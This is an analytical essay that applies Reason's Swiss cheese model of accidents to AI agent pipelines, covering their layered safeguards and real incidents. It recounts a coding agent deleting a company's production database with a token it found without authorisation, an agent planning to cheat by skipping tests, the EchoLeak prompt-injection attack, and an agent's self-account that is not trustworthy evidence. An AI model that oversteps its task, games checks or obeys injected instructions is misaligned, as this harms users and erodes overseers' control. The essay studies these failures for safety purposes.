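# Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model applied to AI agent pipelines

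## The Swiss cheese model and the parts of an AI agent pipeline

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in organisations with many safeguards. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it between the late 1980s and 2000, and safety specialists in aviation, medicine and the oil industry still use it. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A danger can pass through a hole in one slice, but the next slice normally stops it. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up at the same moment.

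Writers on AI safety have borrowed the Swiss cheese model, and it seems to suit AI agents well. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Several checks, each imperfect, stand between a person's instruction and the agent's action. How much safety they add depends on whether they fail separately or together.

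### Hazards, barriers and holes

The best-known version of the model appeared in March 2000 in *Human error*, a three-page paper Reason wrote for doctors in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The paper, which shares its main title with his 1990 book, starts from the defences that every dangerous technology has. Engineers build some, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are people, such as pilots and anaesthetists, or procedures. All of these are barriers, meant to stop a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm.

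*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as an example of a hazard. One slice is the convention for marking left and right on X-rays. Another is the rule that the surgeon signs the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the records and the mark in the operating room. If somebody mislabels the X-ray, the conversation with the patient can still reveal the mistake.

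A hole is a condition in which a barrier fails to stop the hazard. Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in Reason's account are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". The operating-room check may have a hole one afternoon, when the team is short of staff and skips the records, and none the next morning. Holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier decisions. In Reason's view, nearly every accident involves both.

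The Swiss cheese model rests on an argument about blame. What Reason called the person approach traces accidents to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of the people directly involved. Its remedies are poster campaigns, retraining, more procedures, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach assumes that people will make errors even in the best organisations, so investigators focus on how and why the defences failed. Reason granted that blaming a person is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally convenient. But he argued that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that mishaps recur in patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He also cited work on aircraft maintenance that classed about 90% of quality lapses as blameless.

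The same contrast applies to software. If an agent deletes a company's database, the person approach is to blame the model's choice and train a better model. The system approach is to ask why the agent had a password that let it delete the database, and why nothing stopped the command. Retraining is a stronger remedy here than in a hospital, because a developer can change every copy of a model at once, but the agent would still have the password.

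### From a pub napkin to the BMJ

Larouzee and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020) reconstructs the model's history from Reason's publications and from conversations with him and his main collaborator. Reason came to safety through the psychology of everyday slips. He traced his interest to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea and feeding his cat. The disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle, turned his attention to organisations.

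In a 1988 paper, James Reason compared the weaknesses of an industrial plant to resident pathogens, which a body carries without falling ill until other factors combine with them. He hypothesized from this metaphor that accidents are more likely in systems with more pathogens, and that people higher in the hierarchy can introduce more of them. His practical hypothesis was that inspectors can find pathogens before anything goes wrong, whereas they can hardly predict a particular slip.

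The slices began as overlapping planes that John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Reason added the holes. The five planes stood for the parts of any productive organisation, and only the last represented its defences. The first four were senior decision-makers, line management, working conditions and the work itself. Reason published drawings based on this scheme in his book *Human Error* (1990).

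Wreathall brought with him his industry's principle of defence in depth, which means providing several levels of protection so that if one fails, others correct or make up for the failure. The trade journal NEI Magazine lists the five levels of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in order. A plant should prevent deviations from normal operation, detect and control those that occur, protect the reactor core from damage if control fails, mitigate the accident if the core is damaged anyway, and limit the effects of any radioactive release.

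Rob Lee, then head of the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s after seeing the round holes in one of Reason's 1990 drawings. Reason made full use of it only in the BMJ in 2000, for readers who knew less about human factors than pilots or reactor operators did. By then he had published several other versions. A 1993 drawing added a route by which managers' decisions weaken the defences directly, with no slip by an operator. A 1995 drawing ran from top to bottom, with separate routes for human error and failed barriers, and used double-headed arrows to show feedback. Few people took up these versions. As far as Larouzee and Le Coze could establish, the model's critics have addressed only the BMJ version, which was the last and simplest. Larouzee and Le Coze write as defenders of Reason, but their point is fair, since the complaint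 that the model lacks feedback fits the 2000 drawing better than the 1995 one.

### One task, from instruction to command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing login test and then clean up the old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in git, the program most programmers use to keep versions of their code, and branches often exist both on the developer's machine and on a shared server. The clean-up request is based on a real case in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which a user asked the company's coding agent for such a clean-up and the agent deleted branches on the server.

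The request goes first to the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model, scaffold, tools, permissions, review steps and backups together form the pipeline. The scaffold places the developer's request after a **system prompt**, a standing set of instructions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a scaffold whose system prompt includes the agent's role, notes on each tool, and behavioural rules on safety and policy. These rules are meant to stop whatever the operator has ruled out in advance, but they work only if the model follows them.

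The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or open a file. **Trained refusals** can block harmful requests at this step. Developers train models to refuse using human feedback and examples of attacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts safer models as a first line of defence. The model should refuse a request to write a computer virus, but it has no reason to refuse a request to clean up branches.

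The scaffold receives each tool call and can inspect it before running it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval as the gates available at this point. Some of these **scaffold checks** are short pieces of ordinary code. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can run a script, called a hook, before any tool. If the script returns a certain exit code, the scaffold blocks the call, and nothing the model writes can reverse that. A team might use a hook to stop writes to protected files.

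**Permissions** determine which actions the agent can carry out, and should block whole classes of action regardless of why the agent attempts them. Some permissions are rules, and others are credentials. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that a rule in OpenAI's Codex matches the opening words of a command to one of three outcomes: allow, ask or forbid. Credentials limit what the agent can access, so an agent with no key to the shared server cannot delete anything there.

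Repairing the login test is a simple task for this pipeline. The agent searches the code, opens a file and edits it. Claude Code lets read-only tools run without approval. It also allows edits inside the project folder without approval, because version control makes them easy to review. A probe scans the tool results for prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any. Prompt injection means instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent. Then the agent runs the **tests**, which are meant to stop faulty code. They catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. Aider, another of the eleven agents, also checks Python code automatically in three stages, beginning with its syntax.

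To start the clean-up, the agent lists the branches on the server and issues a command to delete those whose names match a pattern. In Claude Code's automatic mode, such a command goes to a **classifier**, a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block the command before it runs. Anthropic names four dangers the classifier should stop: an overeager agent that exceeds its instructions, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to a human.

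**Human approval** was the slice that the classifier has now replaced for most commands. Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, and the user, who knows best what the request meant, was supposed to stop anything that did not fit it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would start with the classifier, with manual approval as the fallback.

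If the command does run, a **sandbox** limits what it can reach. On Linux, Codex can run commands with most of the disk read-only and the network cut off. The deletion then fails because the command can't reach the server. A sandbox can contain a mistake even when nobody has noticed it. Yet five of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined have no built-in sandbox, and in Claude Code it is optional. Pi's developers, whose agent is one of the five, left it out on purpose, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

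**Backups** come last and limit harm after the event. The agent OpenCode records the project's files at each step in a hidden second git repository, so the user can return to an earlier version. That would undo a bad edit to the login code, but restoring a branch deleted on the server would require a separate copy.

Few pipelines have all of these barriers. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about a hundred lines of code, limits steps, cost and running time, and offers optional user confirmation. Codex combines rules, hooks, a language-model reviewer and a sandbox.

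### How AI bodies adopted the picture

Defence in depth reached AI policy from older industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites Reason's BMJ article and argues for the approach using a 1961 accident at Goldsboro, in which an American aircraft released two nuclear bombs and one of them began its detonation process. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, referred to the Swiss cheese model by name and said that "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" "may be advisable". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, kept that sentence and its cautious wording. In November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that developers were adopting the strategy.

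The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more confident in layered safeguards than the earlier edition. It includes a Swiss cheese diagram, with a caption stating that current techniques have flaws but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. The report compares this to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk although none of them works every time. It adds that layers may do less against systemic risks than against accidents, malfunctions and misuse. It still describes the layers as independent, defining defence in depth by "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and advising "layers of independent safeguards".

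Barriers are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. The IAEA requires nuclear designers to make equipment for severe accidents independent, as far as practicable, of the equipment for more frequent ones. However, Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the physical barriers around a nuclear site resemble defence in depth but are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and need a response to go with them.

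Anthropic writes that the injection probe and the classifier for its coding agents "compound", and that the classifier "independently judges" each action. The scaffold supports this by withholding the agent's own prose and all tool results from the classifier, so the planted text that hijacked the agent never reaches it. But the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, and both rely on the same few words from the user to determine what the user allowed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the general question in its subtitle of whether AI has independent safety mechanisms or shared failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states bluntly that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It is unclear whether the barriers around an agent are independent or whether that description was merely carried over from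 the Swiss cheese model.

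## Active failures and latent conditions

Whether barriers fail together depends partly on what causes their holes. James Reason traced holes to active failures and latent conditions, which are fairly easy to tell apart on a ship or in a hospital. They are harder to tell apart with an AI agent, because the same model can delete a file today and leave behind a setting that causes an accident next month.

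### Reason's definitions

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) defined active failures as errors and violations that have an immediate adverse effect. He associated them with front-line operators such as pilots, train drivers and control-room crews. Latent failures, as he then called them, are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time and become evident only when they combine with a local trigger, such as an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. Their defining feature is that they were present well before any recognisable accident began.

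Reason expected latent failures to come mostly from people who work far from the controls, such as designers, senior decision-makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff. Safety researchers call this group the blunt end of a system and the front line its sharp end. Cook and Woods, writing about medicine, also put technology suppliers at the blunt end. They argued that understanding expertise or error at the sharp end requires examining how the blunt end's resources and constraints shape the work there.

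The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized soon after leaving Zeebrugge in March 1987. The active failure was sailing with its bow doors open. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, describes the latent conditions behind it. The ship had only two officers to supervise three widely spaced jobs. The captain had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were shut, and assumed they were because nobody had told him otherwise. Management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge, which other ferries in the fleet later got for a few hundred pounds each.

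Reason's 1990 book has a chapter called *Latent errors and systems disasters*, but by the time of the BMJ paper he was using the term "latent conditions". Larouzee and Le Coze trace the new term to Wreathall's advice that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. Reason accordingly wrote in the BMJ paper that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be.

AHRQ's glossary entry *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)* gives an example that shows why it was sensible to change the term from "latent error" to "latent condition". Somebody programs an infusion pump wrongly, which is the active failure. The hospital uses several types of pump, which makes such slips more likely, and AHRQ still calls this the latent error. But each purchase may have been a good decision at the time, so "error" may be the wrong word.

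According to the BMJ paper, latent conditions do harm in two ways. They can provoke errors in the workplace, through time pressure, fatigue or too few staff. They can also create long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Because of this direct route to the defences, which Reason had added to his 1993 drawing, an accident can happen without any unsafe act, though Reason thought such cases unusual. Suppose a company's nightly backup stops in April because a password has expired, and the main disk fails in October. The company loses its data although no person or agent did anything wrong that day.

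### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason grouped errors and violations together as unsafe acts. In the definition that Larouzee and Le Coze quote from his 1990 book, an error is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, for reasons other than chance. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), another chapter of *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by where the plan went wrong and gives medical examples:

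- **Slip:** the plan was sound but the action did not follow it. A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.
- **Lapse:** memory fails. A nurse gives a dose late.
- **Rule-based mistake:** the person follows the plan, but the plan applies the wrong rule. A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease.
- **Knowledge-based mistake:** the situation is new and the person does not know enough. A junior doctor fails to adjust the dose because he or she does not realise that kidney disease requires it.

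A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually by someone who does not intend the bad outcome. Reason distinguished several kinds. People commit routine violations to cut corners, optimising violations to serve a personal goal such as the thrill of speed, and necessary violations when the rules leave no way to do the job. Exceptional violations occur in unfamiliar situations, as at Chernobyl.

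Reason's example of a necessary violation comes from British Rail, whose rule book forbade railway workers called shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so the shunter had to be standing between them. Reason blamed the practice of adding a prohibition after each accident, until some necessary work can't be done without breaking a rule. A team that adds a line to its agent's instructions after every mishap could create the same problem.

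### Five hypotheses about resident pathogens

Larouzee and Le Coze list five hypotheses that Reason drew from the pathogen metaphor in 1988. He proposed that accidents become more likely as pathogens accumulate, that senior people can introduce more pathogens, and that inspectors can find pathogens before an accident happens. He also proposed that a more complex system can contain more pathogens, but that a simpler system with poorer defences is more vulnerable to those it has.

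Complexity therefore has mixed effects. Mini-SWE-Agent, at about a hundred lines of code, has few places for latent conditions, but one may be enough to cause harm. In a pipeline like Codex's, with rules, hooks, a reviewer and a sandbox, harm would require several holes at once, but there are also more settings for somebody to get wrong. Reason added that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it.

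Reason's numerical evidence came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to design. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes, and that most came from maintenance or managers' decisions. The 8% may be too low. Failure to follow procedures accounted for 16% of the human performance problems, which is also about 8% of all root causes. If Reason calculated his figure that way, he attributed none of the problems with knowledge or communication to operators.

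Reason also argued that competent managers keep creating pathogens because spending on production brings fairly certain results and quick feedback, while feedback on safety is intermittent and often misleading until something goes badly wrong. A software team that turns off its agent's approval prompts will notice the time saved the same afternoon, but it may not find out what the prompts were preventing for another year.

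The hypothesis about finding pathogens in advance matters most in practice, and Reason knew it was unproven. He called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and said it would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, for one particular accident. He wanted a set of general indicators, comparable to a white cell count, with a demonstrated connection to accidents in many different systems. Engineers can do some inspection of this kind on an agent pipeline, such as listing every credential the agent can read or trying to restore a backup. It is harder to tell which of the weaknesses they find matter, and critics complain that the search for latent conditions has no end.

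### Root causes, bugs and hazards

Investigators identify a root cause by working backwards from an accident, and it may well be an active failure. A latent condition exists whether or not an accident ever follows. In Reason's account, each factor in an accident was necessary but not sufficient, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. Picking one as *the* root cause is therefore partly a choice. Reason himself used the term loosely, writing that many of the root causes of the disasters of the 1980s had been present long before.

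A dormant software bug is a fault in code that has not yet been triggered. Many dormant bugs are latent conditions, but so are plenty of things that are not bugs. For example, a setup script might give every new agent the administrator's password to save time. Because the script does what its author intended, it would pass any test of whether it does its job.

A hazard is whatever could cause the harm, such as steam under pressure or an email that carries a prompt injection. A latent condition weakens the barriers against a hazard or makes errors more likely. In AI policy, "hazard" has a looser meaning. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this definition. Under it, a latent condition such as the shared administrator's password would also be a hazard.

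### HFACS and a framework for agents

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's model into a checklist for investigators. Its developers started from military aviation accidents. According to *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*, HFACS has four levels that correspond to the layers of Reason's model. Investigators start with the unsafe act, then examine its preconditions, the supervision, and finally the organisation.

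Unsafe acts divide into errors and violations, though the subdivisions differ slightly from Reason's. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy*, which applies HFACS to cancer treatment, lists skill-based, decision and perceptual errors, and routine and exceptional violations. Unsafe acts are the active failures, and the levels above them cover latent failures. The top level can be hard to fill in from accident records. *Semantic Network Analysis Using Construction Accident Cases to Understand Workers’ Unsafe Acts* dropped the category of organisational climate because the records contained too little information about it.

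In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a similar scheme for agents. They sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or task. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They arise from the other two and come last in the causal chain. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

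| HFACS level | Nearest category in Ezell and colleagues | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts: errors and violations | Cognitive errors: observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | No separate category for violations |
| Preconditions: condition of the worker, environment, personnel factors | Contextual factors: task definition, tools, information | The agent's own limits, such as memory capacity, count as cognitive errors |
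| Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision, inappropriate plans, known problems left uncorrected, supervisory violations | None | Excessive tool access is a contextual factor, but the person who granted it does not appear |
| Organisational influences: resources, culture, processes | System factors: training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | Describes what an organisation built, but not the pressures under which it did so |

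The agent framework's most serious gap is that it has no level for supervision. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. The user, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that he had walked away and forgotten about the agent. An investigator using HFACS would record this as inadequate supervision. The agent framework has an entry for the agent's access but nowhere to record the user's absence.

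HFACS also suits an employer that trains, equips and supervises its own staff, as an air force does, but an AI agent's developer, deployer and user are often separate parties. The framework puts the developer's training data and the deployer's system prompt under the same heading, although neither party can fix the other's. Ezell and colleagues note that system and contextual factors can overlap. For example, an agent's reward function is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix.

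Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without any action by the user. The system factor was a scaffold that filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was the planted email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error was either that the model failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or that it recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. In Reason's terms, the first is a mistake and the second is closer to a violation. The public record does not show which occurred.

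### Four hard cases

Suppose that training has left a model with a tendency to improvise, so that when a tool fails, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. This tendency resembles what Reason called psychological precursors, such as ignorance of the system or poor motivation, which he classed as latent states because each can lead to many different unsafe acts. It exists before the task begins and does no harm until something triggers it, such as an expired password. The tendency is also useful, because when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent needs some improvisation to find a safer approach.

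Reason advised treating the general weakness, which he called a type, rather than the individual unsafe acts that result from it, which he called tokens. He thought it futile to concentrate on tokens because the possible unsafe acts are almost infinite in number and some are bizarre. By this argument, a rule against one workaround will do little to prevent different ones.

Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a database is a test copy and saves a note saying so. Five weeks later, in a new session, the agent reads the note and wipes the database. Wiping the database is an active failure. Writing the note was also an error, but it had no immediate effect, so it meets Reason's definition of a latent failure, which covers actions as well as decisions. His list of sources of latent failures supports this, since it includes maintenance staff. A mechanic who leaves a bolt loose is working directly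 on the machine, but the damage comes later. In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, the note results from a cognitive error when the agent writes it and becomes a contextual factor (false information) when the agent reads it.

An agent can create a latent condition by writing a configuration file that another agent trusts. For example, one agent sets a deployment tool to skip confirmation, which is fine for the test server it is working on. A second agent then finds the file and runs the tool on the live server. The first agent was at the blunt end of this accident, although it had no authority over the second and made no mistake in its own task. This fits badly with Reason's hypothesis that the power to create pathogens rises with rank. In a pipeline, that power depends more on how many other agents read what an agent writes. A person's earlier decision to let agents rely on any file they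 found in the project was also a latent condition.

When an agent breaks a rule and can recite it afterwards, the recital shows that the agent had access to the rule, but not that the failure was a violation. After hours of other text, the rule may have had no influence on the act, which would make the failure more like a lapse. Or the agent may have judged that the rule did not apply, which would be a mistake. To call the failure a violation, an investigator would want evidence that the agent took the rule into account and broke it anyway.

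The best evidence is the reasoning that many models write before they act. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But they warn that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, and that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide them.

The remedy depends on why the agent broke the rule. Repeating the rule just before the risky step may help with a lapse, and clearer wording may help with a mistake. If the agent could not finish the task without breaking the rule, the team should change the task or the rule, as British Rail could have changed its couplings. A hook that blocks the command works in all of these cases, but only if somebody foresaw the command.

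### Whether agents work at the sharp end, the blunt end or both

Treating the model's act as the active failure is a good working rule, but it has exceptions. The model usually acts last before the harm, the logs record what it did, and investigators can then examine the rest of the pipeline for latent conditions. Ezell and colleagues come close to this rule when they put cognitive errors nearest to the incident. However, the note about the database was a model's act that did no immediate harm, and in the backup example no agent acted.

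The model's dispositions can also be read as latent conditions that its developer created in training. They meet Reason's test, since they exist long before the accident and come from people far removed from it. Every copy of the model shares them, which makes them a clear example of a type. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The result closely resembles a latent condition that did not come from an error.

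This reading faces two objections. First, Reason knew that human operators also bring dispositions to work, including proneness to error, and he still classed what they did as active failures. An act can therefore be an active failure even when it results from a latent disposition. Second, a disposition explains little if the accident is the only evidence for it. Saying that an agent improvised because it tends to improvise is the kind of hindsight that Reason thought would undermine his metaphor. The explanation is more informative when testers can measure the tendency beforehand. The GPT-4o case suggests that they would have to test the finished model, because checking each change separately was not enough.

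On the third reading, an agent works at the sharp end and the blunt end at once. Agents write code, configuration files and notes that other agents later depend on. In a hospital or factory, designers and system architects do this kind of work at the blunt end. A single act can also belong to both ends. An agent that switches off a failing test to get its change accepted removes a barrier immediately and leaves a hole for whoever works on the code next. One objection is that blunt-end work also includes setting budgets, deadlines and goals, which people still mostly do. Placing agents at the blunt end could distract from the manager who let them edit shared files.

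The third reading nevertheless fits Reason's definitions best, as long as investigators classify acts rather than actors. This reading also makes their work harder, because they must find out which session produced each note and file. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If an agent acts on a wrong note five weeks after it was written, the developer may have deleted the record of the session that produced the note.

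## Latent conditions in real agent incidents

Two cases from 2026 have enough published detail to try applying Reason's categories to real agents. In the first, a coding agent deleted a company's database, and the founder knew within minutes. The second is a set of 22 failures in a personal assistant whose owner did not notice them for hours, days or weeks. Latent conditions contributed to both, but were much easier to find in advance in the first.

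### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). He was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that did not match.

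The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume, including the production database and its backups.

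The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote that this happened "yesterday", on a Friday afternoon, and *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April. The AI Incident Database also gives 24 April for the deletion. Some reports seem to have confused the day of the deletion with the day of the post. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (ChatAI, 2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

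Early reports also overstated the loss. Crane wrote his post while drivers were arriving at car rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) therefore lists "significant data loss".

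On Monday 27 April, however, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the customer had all its data back. He explained that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He did not say which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane was without three months of records for a weekend rather than permanently, because of a barrier he had not known he could count on.

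### Who created each condition

In Reason's terms, the credential mismatch was the local trigger, the agent's deletion was the active failure, and the other four conditions below were latent. "The loss" means the weekend without recent data, since nothing seems to have been lost permanently.

| Condition | Who created it, and when | Would removing it alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
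| Credential mismatch in staging | Unknown | Yes on that day, but another obstacle might have led to the same result |
| Agent's choice to delete a volume | The agent, on 24 April | Yes |
| Token in an unrelated file | PocketOS, at some point after creating the token for its domains | Probably, unless the agent had found another credential |
| Token with authority over the whole account | Railway, when it designed its tokens, and PocketOS, when it created this one | Only if the new token could not delete production volumes |
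| Immediate deletion through the API | Railway, when it built the API | Yes with a delay, doubtful with a confirmation step |
| Backups in the volume they protected | Railway, when it designed the backups, and PocketOS, by keeping no recent copy elsewhere | No, but it would have cut the loss to the changes since the last backup |

The token's authority is the most disputed of these conditions. Crane complained that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. But he conceded that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

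A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even Railway's narrowest type of token can do anything within its environment, so a token created to change domains in production can also delete production volumes. PocketOS needed a token that worked only for domains, and Railway did not offer one.

The missing delay is a clearer case. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but it erased volumes deleted through the API immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

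Crane also wanted the API to ask for confirmation. In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a discussion of his post on the forum Hacker News, one commenter asked whether a chatbot would just send the word DELETE too. Crane's post had partly answered this objection by asking for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. A delay has the advantage of working even if nobody is paying attention when the request arrives.

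The backups were stored in the same volume as the data, so they only appeared to be a barrier against deletion. A copy in the same volume can reverse a bad edit, but it is lost when the whole volume is deleted. Railway's help page *Backups* lists this among its caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane wrote on Hacker News that he had trusted the backups of a widely used infrastructure company. Railway can make backups every 24 hours, so a copy stored elsewhere on that schedule would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings.

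Some barriers should have stopped the agent before its request reached Railway. Crane had given it written project rules, and he quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask him before running commands. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, while many commenters blamed Crane. The table does not show who was right, because any one of several parties could have prevented the loss on its own.

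### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this reply a confession and made it the centre of his post.

The agent's confession is weak evidence about the cause. A model can write a convincing explanation from the text in its context, whether or not it matches what produced the action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, makes the same point and recommends session logs over an agent's own account. The interviewer also asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session. If it came from a new one, the agent was in effect interpreting a record of someone else's work.

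The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that, as the agent quoted it, did not cover what it had done. The quoted rule forbids destructive git commands, such as a forced overwrite of a shared branch, unless the user requests them, and deleting a volume is not a git command. ServiceNow describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on destructive commands without a request, and the agent did break the rule under that wording.

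Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* makes one part of the confession plausible. It describes a volume as having an instance in a specific environment, but the deletion command takes the ID of the volume itself. An agent working on a staging database could therefore delete the production data too. If this happened, the separation between staging and production was another barrier with a hole in it. The session log may show whether it did.

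### Warnings before the deletion

People can know about a latent condition before an incident. Railway's documentation described both the permanent deletion and what would happen to the backups, and customers had already run into the danger.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported using the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The deleted volume held production data. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention any disaster backups, and the thread later closed for lack of activity. Around March, another customer had reported that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, *Volume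 Removal By Integrated AI Agent*).

The 13 April case suggests that the lack of a delay in the API mattered more than PocketOS's token storage. The case involved no stray token, and the customer described the deletion as their own mistake and didn't mention an agent. Better token storage at PocketOS would not have helped this customer, but a delay in the API would have protected both companies. This fits Reason's advice to treat a general weakness instead of the individual acts that result from it.

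Customers had also asked for safer tokens. Months before the incident, mariocodesforfun started the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, where a later commenter wanted a read-only token for peace of mind when using AI agents. According to the accepted answer in another thread there, dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, Railway has no read-only tokens. The answer recommends instructing the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, but a very similar rule did not protect PocketOS.

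Reason's hope that inspectors can find latent conditions before an accident therefore looks realistic here. PocketOS could have listed the credentials the agent could reach and read Railway's page on backups, and Railway could have treated the 13 April report as a fault in the API. These weaknesses are easier to pick out after the deletion, though, since both companies presumably had many others that never caused harm.

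### Twenty-two silent failures

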